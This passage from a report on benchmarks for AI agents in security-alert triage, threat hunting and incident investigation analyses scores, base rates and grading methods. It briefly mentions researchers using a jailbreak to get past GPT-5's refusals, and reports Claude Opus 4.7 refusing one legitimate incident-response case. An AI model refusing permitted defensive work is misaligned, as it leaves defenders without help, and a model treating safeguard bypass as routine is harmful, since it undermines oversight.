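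They used it to test CORTEX, which divides triage among several language-model agents. One agent decides which kinds of behaviour an alert involves, others collect evidence with a checklist for each kind, and the last writes the verdict. The system cautiously escalates an alert if the conditions for escalation on any checklist are met. The checklists can be crude. An impossible-travel alert, for example, needs action if two sign-ins are more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have made the journey in the time between them. The accountant's case meets that condition whether the second sign-in came from a thief or from her own phone with a wrongly recorded location.

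Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single model that sees only the alert and with one that can use CORTEX's tools. The recall figures below are calculated from their other scores.

| System | F1, alerts needing action | Recall | False-positive rate | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 0.61 | 0.65 | 29.8% | 28 seconds |
| One model with tools | 0.66 | 0.69 | 24.9% | 45 seconds |
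| CORTEX | 0.78 | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152 seconds |

CORTEX has the best scores but still misses about 22 per cent of the alerts that need action. It also processes nearly six times as much text as the single model with tools, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the division of labour.

Wei and colleagues say they compute the false-positive rate on non-actionable predictions, which taken literally would make it the share of dismissed alerts that needed action. The published scores can be used to test this reading, because the rate and the F1 scores for the two verdicts together determine what share of the test alerts needed action, and that share must be the same for all three systems. If the false-positive rate has its usual meaning, the share of harmless alerts that a system escalates, the result is about 39 per cent for each system. Under the literal reading,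 it would be 43, 42 and 39 per cent. CORTEX's reported rate of 14.2 per cent is therefore almost certainly the share of harmless alerts it escalates.

### Prevalence inside and outside the company

The calculation also shows that 39 per cent of the test alerts needed action, although Wei and colleagues write in their introduction that only a small fraction of a SOC's alerts are genuine attacks. Data taken from a working SOC may therefore not contain the same proportion of attacks as the SOC's overall alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 cases rebuilt from patterns in real incidents, has an even higher share of attacks, although its false-positive share of 40.2 per cent is meant to approximate production.

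| Data | What counts as positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, all alerts | An analyst added it to an investigation | 13% |
| Microsoft, 12 regions | A customer graded the incident a true positive | 19% |
| Sophos, without automatically closed alerts | An analyst added it to an investigation | 34% |
| CORTEX test | The alert needed action | about 39% |
| Rieger and colleagues' lab | A staged attack caused the alert | 58% |
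| *SIR-Bench* | The case is a real attack | 60% |

The two Sophos rows come from the same six months, in which analysts investigated 161,886 of 1,202,868 alerts. Excluding the alerts that the system had already closed removed none of the investigated ones, so their prevalence rose from 13 to 34 per cent.

This also changes how useful the system looks. Turcotte and colleagues could remove 34 per cent of the remaining alerts from the analysts' queue while wrongly closing 1.5 per cent of those that analysts would have investigated. Including the alerts that the system had closed earlier, the reduction is about 74 per cent. Both figures are correct, but using the larger one means assuming that the earlier closures were right.

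Data sets also differ in how much the alerts have been filtered before a test. At Sophos, software removes duplicates and applies filtering rules before an analyst sees the alerts. The public AIT alerts come straight from the detectors and include thousands of near-copies from a single scan. Turcotte and colleagues point out that a triage system can remove a much larger share of alerts from such data, since most of the easy ones are still there. A high reduction on AIT is therefore weak evidence of what the system would add to a SOC that already filters its alerts.

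### Two industrial logs

Internal data are not always harder than public data, as *Try with Simpler* shows. It tests seven log detectors on three public datasets (HDFS, BGL and Spirit) and two private logs, one from a Chinese university's network centre and one from a large car company. It splits all five datasets chronologically.

DeepLog has an F1 of 0.995 on the university log and 0.97 on the car company's, but its precision on the public BGL log is only 0.16. The private logs are simpler in some ways. The university log has 23 event types, compared with 431 in BGL. Twelve of the 23 first appear in the test period, but they evidently lowered DeepLog's F1 very little.

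The labels may also have helped. At both organisations, monitoring software raised alerts using fixed rules, and staff then removed the false alarms. Any problem that broke no rule was therefore labelled normal. A detector can score highly by learning those rules, and the test cannot show whether it would find problems that the monitoring software misses.

The share of anomalous five-minute windows in the university log drops from 21 per cent in the training period to 2 per cent in the test period. The test contains about 170 anomalous windows, so the difference between an F1 of 0.995 and one of 0.988 is two or three windows. The anomalies include security breaches, system failures and network problems, but the results do not separate them. The car company's share of anomalous windows is confidential, so a reader can't work out how well a detector that flags every window would score.

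### Age and context

Public data stays the same while the systems it came from change. GUIDE was two years old when Freitas and colleagues added priority labels to it, and they noted that it predates many of the detectors in today's queues. Internal data can be as recent as last week, but it changes between tests, so it may be unclear whether a higher score means the model improved or the incidents got easier. Freitas and Gharib do not require each weekly model to beat the previous one, because new detectors and products make scores fluctuate.

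Internal tests can also draw on more context. Turcotte and colleagues' model uses the share of similar alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both at the same customer and across all customers. A scan alert that nearly always comes from one customer's own scanner may indicate a real threat at another. GUIDE has 45 columns of details about each incident and its evidence, but a system tested on it can't search logs or ask anyone questions. It may do badly simply because it lacks the information that would have settled the case.

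### Tests with unreleased cases

Security companies also publish scores from cases that nobody else can see. Simbian's leaderboard, for example, ranks language models on unreleased cases. Secrecy keeps the cases out of models' training data, but outsiders can't tell whether the labels are right, whether the cases resemble their own alerts, or whether the company chose cases that suit its product.

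Rapid7 (2025) advertises 99.93 per cent accuracy for its AI Alert Triage, but a single percentage is hard to interpret. If 7 in every 10,000 alerts were attacks, a program that closed every alert unread would be just as accurate, whereas 99.93 per cent would be an extraordinary result if half the alerts were attacks. A buyer would need to know what share of the alerts were attacks, how many attacks the tool missed and who decided which alerts were attacks.

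When a company publishes more than one figure, outsiders can at least check whether the figures are consistent. They can work out this way that Microsoft's 2.4 per cent of incidents amounts to 19 per cent of true positives, and which definition of the false-positive rate Wei and colleagues used. Outsiders can check a leaderboard by running the same models on public cases and comparing the rankings, although the rankings could differ because the cases differ and not because either test is flawed.

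A SOC with access to the product can also run it on its own closed incidents. These have the right prevalence and context, but their labels are the SOC's earlier verdicts. To find out whether the product catches attacks that the SOC's analysts missed, the SOC would have to re-examine a sample of incidents, including ones that both the analysts and the product dismissed.

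## Alert triage by agents that gather their own evidence

An analyst who gets an alert like the one on the accountant's second sign-in has to decide what else to look up, and poor searches could lead to the wrong verdict. ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, includes this step, unlike benchmarks that supply the relevant logs.

### From replayed logs to a hidden label

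ALERT-BENCH takes its logs from AIT-LDSv2. Of its eight simulated networks, Tsegai and colleagues chose the one with the fewest alerts, which made it affordable to run several agents on the same cases. They produce and score each case as follows:

1. They replay four days of logs through Wazuh, which serves as the SIEM, keeping the original times and machine names. Wazuh and Suricata supply the alerts.
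2. A program labels the alerts by event matching, and unmatched alerts count as benign.
3. They draw a fixed sample of 1,247 alerts in roughly the original proportions.
4. The agent receives one alert without its label. It can list other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for a user or address, count alerts, look for spikes and rare combinations, and check which machine an identifier belongs to.
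5. The agent escalates or dismisses the alert and gives a reason. A program compares the verdict with the label.

The agent can't find out whether an employee is travelling or whether someone approved maintenance. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts remain ambiguous without such facts.

The sample has 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones. Of the attack alerts, 126 come from the attacker guessing the addresses of hidden web pages, 94 from a scan of the WordPress site for known flaws, three from a scan for network services and two from the attacker taking full control of a server. None comes from the web shell upload or the password cracking, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can recognise noisy web scans.

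### Five methods on GPT-4.1

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and each investigated every alert once. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Procedure | Attack alerts escalated, of 225 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 134 | 1 | 0.744 |
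| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 109 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct runs and a majority vote | 103 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then criticism and revision of the verdict | 110 | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then a list of checking questions to answer | 67 | 69 | 0.371 |

Even Direct-Prompt, the best method, dismissed 40.4 per cent of attack alerts (91). It also processed the fewest tokens (short pieces of text), about 5,000 per alert, compared with about 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

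The methods often missed different alerts, so together they escalated 199 of the 225. Combining them would not have solved the problem, because escalating every alert that any method escalated would also have produced 143 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.70.

All 225 attack alerts come from one intrusion, so missing 40.4 per cent of them does not mean missing the attack. An analyst who received the other 134 would almost certainly notice the scans. The miss rate would matter more in a SOC where each alert came from a separate attack.

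#### Empty searches

ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3 per cent when at least one did. The figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0 and 27.6 per cent. Across all five methods, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed an investigation that had found no records.

An empty search result may mean that nothing else happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong name or period. The agents had no step for checking which was true, and further searching often made their triage worse. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9 per cent after two empty searches.

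Empty searches may not have caused all of these errors, since some alerts may be hard both to search for and to judge. However, Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, escalating 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct found no records much more often, which helps explain its lower overall score.

#### Self-review

Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Most of the changes turned dismissals into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong, and the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67.

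Both methods had an F1 of about 0.67 before these reviews. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving any new records, so it was usually reinterpreting evidence it already had.

#### Effort before dismissal

Since a dismissed alert may get no further review, an agent should investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The five methods made about the same number of searches in both cases, but four of them found less before dismissing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

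This comparison mixes different kinds of alerts. Most dismissals concern routine events such as mail logins, which may have fewer related records than a web scan. The comparison therefore shows that the methods do not require more evidence for dismissal, but it does not show how many errors this caused.

### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these problems. It divides the work between four components that share a record of the investigation:

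- The Strategist, a language model, chooses up to five searches and then commits itself to a verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing.
- The Adversary, a separate call to the language model, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
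- The Judge, another call to the model, gives the final verdict or asks for another round of searches, up to a total of three rounds.

The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can dismiss one only with evidence of a harmless explanation or after a sufficiently complete search.

In one case, a user logged in to her mail seven times in three minutes from an address inside the company. The Strategist called this an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, reasoning that the logins were too close together for normal use. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

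On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.958. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the five methods, but a perfect system would have sent 18.0 per cent. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 US cents. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

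The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict 31 times, correctly each time. In all 31 cases the verdict had been to escalate a benign alert, so this review removed false alarms but never corrected the dismissal of a real attack. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never requested a second round.

#### Which parts of AIDA matter

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA this way on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attack alerts. The counts are again calculated from their rates.

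| Version | Attack alerts escalated, of 54 | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system's F1 is 0.035 higher than the Strategist's alone (95 per cent confidence interval −0.004 to 0.093), and adding the Adversary to the other two raises F1 by 0.006 (−0.020 to 0.061). Neither difference is statistically significant, since both intervals include zero. Only removing the Judge makes a clear difference, lowering F1 by 0.057 (0.008 to 0.131).

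The Strategist alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement, using less than a fifth of the full system's tokens. Like ReAct, it is a single agent with up to five searches, yet ReAct's F1 on the full sample was only 0.625. The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the gap. They tell the model that missing an attack is much worse than raising a false alarm, that an empty search is not evidence of harmlessness, and that for scans, the content of the alert may be the only sign of an attack. The last instruction suits this sample because nearly all its attack alerts come from scans.

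Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network. They do not report testing ReAct or Direct-Prompt with the Strategist's instructions, so it is unclear how much of AIDA's advantage a better prompt alone could have produced.

Performance also depends on the model. In the full system, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952 on the 300 alerts, while four other open-weight models scored between 0.10 and 0.78. One of the four, Gemma4 31B, escalated every attack alert but raised 31 false alarms.

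### Labels predictable from the rule number

Each alert carries the number of the rule that raised it. Tsegai and colleagues list how many attack and benign alerts in the sample came from each rule:

| Rule | What triggers it | Attack | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31101 | A web server returns a 400-type error | 187 | 0 |
| 31151 | Repeated 400-type errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| 9701 | A successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
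| 20101 | A generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| 86601 | The start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| 52507 | An antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 others | Various | 2 | 16 |

A program that escalated every alert from rules 31101 and 31151 and dismissed the rest, without making any searches, would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Its precision would be 1, its recall 0.978 and its F1 0.989, higher than AIDA's.

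Tsegai and colleagues do not make this calculation, and comparing the program with their agents would be unfair, because someone has to look at the labels to choose the two rules and the agents never saw the labels. The program would also probably fail on a real website, where mistyped addresses, broken links and search engines' crawlers cause 400-type errors all the time.

An agent could get a high F1 on this sample without investigating well. One that labelled every web error hostile and everything else harmless would score 0.989, because the sample has no benign web errors and only five attack alerts of other kinds. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scan alerts but only one of the other five. Its searches and the mail-login case show that it did more than check the rule number, but F1 doesn't measure how much the extra work helped.

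The comparison between methods is still valid for these alerts, as are the counts of correct verdicts that self-review made wrong. The wrong dismissals are still mistakes despite the calculation. An agent that finds only a single web error has some reason to dismiss it, since such errors are usually harmless, but here a better search would have found the rest of the scan.

One way to detect shortcuts is to grade an agent's searches as well as its verdict. The software company Elastic does this in its benchmark, where an answer without the necessary tool calls can score at most 6 out of 10. However, all the prompts in its agent test concern the same staged intrusion, so the test provides little evidence of how often a model would escalate harmless alerts.

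### AIDA on a second network

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA, with the same instructions, on another of the eight AIT networks. Only 20 of the 337 alerts in this sample, about 6 per cent, belonged to the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927.

The result shows that AIDA's performance does not depend on one network's names and addresses. But the same researchers scripted both break-ins from the same templates. Also, 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall of about 75 to 99.9 per cent. Tsegai and colleagues give no results for the five simpler methods on this network and no full count of alerts by rule, so readers cannot check whether the rule number predicts the labels there too.

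The one miss also came from a failed search. The Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a scan, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then agreed to dismiss the alert.

### Benchmarks that supply the evidence

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) test triage by giving the agent the relevant data and leaving it to find the evidence within it. Their benchmark, SIABENCH, came out in March 2026 and has 135 triage cases. To make these, they split recorded network traffic from two public datasets into files of about 10,000 packets and ran two intrusion detectors on the files. The agent receives an alert and the matching traffic file, which it can examine with command-line tools, and has to say whether the alert is a true or false positive. The answer key comes from the datasets' own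 traffic labels.

The table shows how many cases of each kind the models got right.

| Model | TII-SSRC-23: attacks, of 50 | TII-SSRC-23: benign, of 50 | CIC-IDS2017: attacks, of 5 | CIC-IDS2017: benign, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5 was right in 98 per cent of the TII-SSRC-23 cases, far better than GPT-4.1 with any of the five methods on ALERT-BENCH. The models and attacks differ too, so this gap does not measure how much harder triage becomes when an agent must find its own evidence. TII-SSRC-23 also makes the task easier by keeping attack and benign traffic in separate recordings, so any sign of an attack in a file reveals the answer.

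GPT-5 sometimes refused to work on the benchmark's cases, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules. A SOC using the model without the jailbreak might get more refusals.

Reaching a correct verdict is also much easier than giving a full account of an attack. The second part of SIABENCH has several questions about each of 25 incidents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model, correctly answered an average of about 82 per cent of the questions per incident, but got every question right in only eight incidents.

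A model given the relevant evidence may still flag harmless activity. Anand and colleagues gave models the relevant audit logs, and the two Gemini models flagged most of the harmless chunks. The models in *SecAlertBench* had even less evidence, since they saw only the alert itself. The benchmark has 8,322 alerts from the SOCs of three large companies. On average, 16 models caught 79.7 per cent of the attacks but also flagged 44.1 per cent of the other alerts.

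*SecAlertBench* counts failed attacks as attacks, so some misses may come from models that label only successful break-ins as attacks. In its published example, an attacker tries to exploit Log4Shell, a well-known flaw, and the server rejects the request.

### Small numbers of attacks

The CIC-IDS2017 part of SIABENCH has only five attacks. Each of the four models caught four of them, but GPT-5 got every benign case right, while GPT-4o mini got fewer than half right. Five attacks are too few to show which model is better at catching them, because a score of four out of five is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

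Catching five out of five attacks is weak evidence of a high detection rate. A model that catches 48 per cent of attacks in the long run has a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), which is the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95 per cent interval. In Anand and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick's perfect score on one dataset did not carry over to another. On the researchers' own recordings, it caught all five attacks in the alert task and flagged none of the 21 harmless chunks, for an F1 of 1.00. On the older OpTC logs, it again caught all five attacks but flagged 24 of 145 harmless chunks, for an F1 of 0.29.

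DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy of 85.7 per cent on the CIC-IDS2017 cases hides the problem, because a program would get the same score by calling all 35 alerts false positives.

Repeating a test does not make up for having too few cases. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested an agent on an earlier version of the AIT logs. They invented one alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of logs from either an attack or harmless activity. The agent chose from prepared database queries, could write one of its own, and searched other logs for keywords. It could also answer "uncertain" or repeat the process once.

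Eilertsen and colleagues planned 100 runs for each of four language models. Language models can give different answers to identical input, so repeated runs can show how consistently a model judges the same half-hour. But even 100 correct verdicts on one attack wouldn't show how well the model judges other attacks.

### Results with a newer model

GPT-4.1 was a year and a half old when ALERT-BENCH came out, and developers have since released much stronger models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested one of them, Google's Gemini 4, in a simulated company with 35 log sources. Software first combined suspicious signals into alerts. Gemini 4 then received each alert with up to 25 related events and background on the people and machines involved, and decided whether to close it. In another version of the test, it could also use tools to investigate.

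In one simulated two-day period, the software raised alerts on 39 of 73 attacks. The table shows how many of those 39 had no alerts left after triage.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Attacks left without an alert, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 with tools | 9.3 | 9 |

Gemini 4 removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but it also removed every alert for 31 per cent of the detected attacks. With tools, it missed 23 per cent of the attacks but left nearly three times as many false alarms. The two setups differed by only three attacks in a single test, which is too small a difference to show that gathering more evidence helped. Canale also ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting, so the model might do better with more computation.

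These figures avoid one weakness of ALERT-BENCH because they count an attack as lost only when no alert about it remains open. Without tools, Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, but some of those attacks still had other open alerts.

Canale then limited what the model could decide. Rare and severe signals and high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The new system also used better rules for combining signals. Over three simulated two-day periods, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the model lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. Over three new periods, it lost 4 of 23. The first result could not show that the limits prevent losses, because zero losses out of 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 14 per cent.

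## Multi-step investigation, threat hunting and the grading of written findings

Once an analyst escalates an alert, someone has to investigate what happened. If the 09:10 sign-in to the accountant's account came from a thief, the SOC needs to know how the thief got the password, which files they opened and whether they reached other accounts. In threat hunting, an analyst searches the logs for an intruder without an alert to start from. Both jobs end in written findings rather than a decision to escalate or dismiss, so a benchmark needs a rule for deciding how much of an answer is right.

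### Questions drawn from a graph of alerts

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests investigation with questions that an agent answers by querying a database. The data comes from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products, which has its own tenant (account) in Microsoft's cloud. Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on it, each modelled on a real one. The logs fill 57 tables of 8 to 139 columns each. Nobody tells the agent what the columns are, so it has to explore the tables before it can search them properly.

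Wu and colleagues draw a graph of each attack to produce the questions. The points on the graph are alerts and the entities named in them, such as user accounts or addresses, and lines join each alert to its entities. An analyst who notices an account in one alert and looks for other alerts about it follows two of these lines.

A program picks two alerts. The first alert and two of its entities become the background to the question, and an entity from the second alert becomes the answer. The program chooses entities as far as possible from the other alert, which lengthens the path from background to answer. A language model then words the question and writes out the shortest path as a step-by-step solution. This method produced 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test.

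#### One question and its partial credit

The answer to one question is an account's security identifier (SID), a code that Windows uses to recognise the account. The reference solution finds the user's ID, then uses it to look up the SID. GPT-4o took a longer route. It found the user ID in the sign-in logs, searched two email logs, and used a message ID to find the SID. It still got full marks because the score depends on the answer, not the route.

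A correct final answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the grader gives partial credit for each earlier step whose result it contains. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the step after it. An agent that submitted only the user ID would get 0.4. On a four-step path, an agent that reported all three intermediate results but got the answer wrong would get 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064, or 0.624. Partial credit stays below 0.67 however long the path is.

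The average reward can therefore be higher than the share of questions that a model answers correctly. On 100 two-step questions, a model averages 0.60 whether it answers 60 correctly and earns nothing on the other 40, or answers 50 correctly, gives only the first step on 25 and earns nothing on the other 25. Partial credit also depends on what the agent writes in its answer, so an agent that found the user ID but left it out would get no credit for it.

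#### Scores from 2025 to 2026

| Results | Best model | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | o4-mini | 0.368 |
| Microsoft's update, October 2025 | GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.562 |
| Version for the ICML conference, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

In the ICML version, GPT-5.1 comes second with 0.582 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third with 0.487. Models in the first version averaged 0.249. The 13 oldest models in the ICML table have the same average, and the best of them, o4-mini, scores 0.368, so the higher scores evidently come from newer models rather than an easier test.

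With 589 questions, the sampling error on a score near 0.6 could be about plus or minus 0.04. The gap between the top two models is smaller than that, while the rise in scores since the first version is much larger. But all the questions concern eight attacks on one company, so the results could shift by more than 0.04 on different attacks.

Microsoft noted that GPT-5 had nearly matched the best result from special prompting techniques, 56.3 per cent. The older GPT-4o achieved that result with up to three attempts at each question, retrying after the grader marked an answer wrong, but a SOC has no such grader. With a single attempt, GPT-4o's best result was 39.0 per cent.

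Wu and colleagues think the models probably hadn't seen the benchmark in training, because it was new. This argument gets weaker with each new model, because the questions have been public since 2025. Microsoft also uses the benchmark to find weaknesses in its own security models, so a high score for one of those models would be poor evidence of how well it performs elsewhere.

### Hunting without an alert

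In the ICML version, Wu and colleagues also varied which data GPT-4o could search. Its average reward was 0.260 with both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 without the alert tables, and 0.459 with only the alert tables. The last result is unsurprising because the questions and answers come from the alerts, so the raw logs are mostly a distraction. Even without the alert tables, GPT-4o had a starting point, since each question describes the first alert. Anand and colleagues also gave their models a starting point. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* is nominally about hunting but guides the model through a standard workflow.

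*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the agent no starting point. It combines 105 attack procedures from OTRF, the public collection of Windows lab recordings, into 26 campaigns. For each campaign, a simulator shifts the times, disguises the names and produces a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The agent searches the database and submits the exact time of every malicious event it finds. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agent gets a general briefing on the threat and can make up to 50 queries.

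Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found an average of 3.8 per cent of the malicious events. Chona and colleagues set the pass mark at 50 per cent of the events for every attack tactic, which they consider the minimum for unsupervised use. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50 per cent on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it on any.

#### How 3.8 per cent can also be 46 per cent

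Simbian, the security company that released the benchmark, gives a much higher figure for the same model in its press release: 46 per cent of the attack evidence per tactic. Both figures can be right if some tactics leave far more records than others. In this invented campaign, one noisy tactic produces nearly all the malicious events:

| Tactic | Malicious events | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
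| Noisy | 960 | 10 | 1% |
| Quiet | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Also quiet | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All events | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The average of the three tactics is 47 per cent, although the agent found only 3.8 per cent of the events. If real campaigns are like this, most of the missed events are repeats, and the events the agent did find would give an analyst plenty to start an investigation. An average across tactics can also hide a tactic that the agent missed completely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63 per cent on its best tactic, according to Security Today (2026).

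#### The labels and the company behind them

The answer key comes from Sigma rules, detection rules written in a widely used open format. A program that ran the same rules over the original recordings could therefore find most of the labelled events without a language model. SOCs hunt mainly to find what their rules miss, and the answer key probably contains few such events.

Kumar is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work. The company argues that language models need a "sophisticated harness" of other software around them, so low scores for models without one support its argument. Simbian advertises 95 per cent accuracy for its own technology, but that figure comes from customers' networks, not this benchmark.

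The low scores may still reflect a real difficulty. An agent that starts with an alert can stop once it has explained it, but a hunter doesn't know how many malicious events there are, or whether there are any. Black Hat MEA reports that some models stopped with queries left because they judged the hunt complete. However, every database in the test contains an attack, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report an intruder in a clean network.

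### Silent traces on a compromised server

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a case between these two, in which alerts reveal only part of an intrusion. They attacked ten cloud servers, two running Windows and eight running Linux, and copied each server's disk. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the attacker's actions raised alerts, and the rest left only traces on the disk. For each server, the agent receives the disk copy, the alerts and the results of routine security scans. It then writes reports on the intrusion, the software flaws and the weak settings, and a plan to repair the server.

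Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each covering something a good report should contain, such as a scheduled task that restarts the attacker's program. Each checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection: one for finding the problem, one for the evidence and one for the cause. It is worth up to two more for planning, depending on whether the proposed repair is correct and complete.

The table compares a conventional scan with the mean of the 23 models. Some of the means are calculated from the models' individual scores. All figures are percentages of the available points.

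| Type of problem | Scan, detection | Models, detection | Models, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs, files and addresses | 43.6 | 75.4 | 46.7 |
| Persistence | 2.1 | 58.8 | 36.7 |
| Weak settings | 20.7 | 69.1 | 55.3 |
| Software flaws | 50.0 | 63.3 | 50.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents deal well with what the alerts expose but rarely search the rest of the disk. The lower score for persistence fits this, since an attacker's way back in may sit inactive in a settings file until someone restarts the machine. But the models found far more persistence changes than the scan did, so they can find some things that no tool has flagged. Unlike a threat hunter, though, they had the advantage of searching only one machine and knowing that someone had broken into it.

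No model detected and repaired everything on any of the ten servers. GPT-5.5 came closest on detection, scoring 96.5 per cent on a server that the attacker had entered through a Log4j flaw, but its repair plan for that server scored only 33.3 per cent. The models had probably learned a lot about the Log4j flaw in training because it is so well known.

Every model did better at detection than at planning. The models' plans usually began with a correct step, such as stopping the malicious program, but often left out later ones, such as changing stolen passwords or checking that the service still worked. A SOC that followed such a plan could remove the visible damage but leave the attacker with a valid password.

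Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest averages, 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 per cent for planning, but these cover only nine of the ten servers. It refused to work on the tenth, which a malicious software package had infected. A refusal is about as useful to a SOC during an incident as an empty report. If it were scored as zero, the model's averages would fall to 71.1 and 59.2, and it would lose first place on both.

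### Four ways to grade a finding

Chona and colleagues use exact matching, which requires little computation and gives the same result every time. It suits answers with only one correct form, such as a time or an address. But if the answer key has 09:10:04 and the agent submits 09:10:05, the agent gets no credit, even if it described the attack perfectly. Partial credit reduces this problem, but someone has to decide in advance which intermediate results deserve it. An agent that takes a sensible route outside the reference path, as GPT-4o did with the emails, earns no credit for its intermediate findings if it gets the final answer wrong.

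Full reports can describe the same finding in different words, so Wang and colleagues have three language models grade each report against the checkpoints, then average their scores. The graders, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, are also among the 23 models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro came near the bottom despite grading its own reports, so any bias towards a grader's own work had a limited effect, but even a small bias could change a close ranking. Averaging reduces the effect of errors specific to one grader, but not of errors that all three make.

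#### Matching by shared words

*SIR-Bench*, from Amazon Web Services, uses a fourth method, which compares the words of a report with those of an expert's answer. Its 794 cases come from 129 patterns in the company's anonymised incident records. For each pattern, scripts build a customer's cloud environment and carry out the attack, or harmless activity that resembles one. A language model then produces variations with different names, times and techniques, and security engineers reject about 15 per cent of them. Because each pattern averages about six cases, the results are less certain than they would be with 794 unrelated incidents.

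The benchmark measures whether the agent correctly decides if the case is an attack, how many of the experts' findings it reports, and whether it uses the expected tools. It gives separate figures for "novel" findings, which an agent can learn only by searching beyond the alert. Amazon's own agent used all the expected tools in every case, so the tool metric can't distinguish between agents at that level.

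To count findings, a program compares each one on the experts' list with each claim in the agent's report. It uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. A score above 0.42 counts as a match. Suppose the expert's finding is "The stolen key assumed the backup role at 09:14":

| Claim in the agent's report | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L | Counts as a match |
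|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen key assumed the admin role at 09:14 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | Yes, although the role is wrong |
| An intruder used leaked credentials to gain backup privileges | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | No, although it is right |

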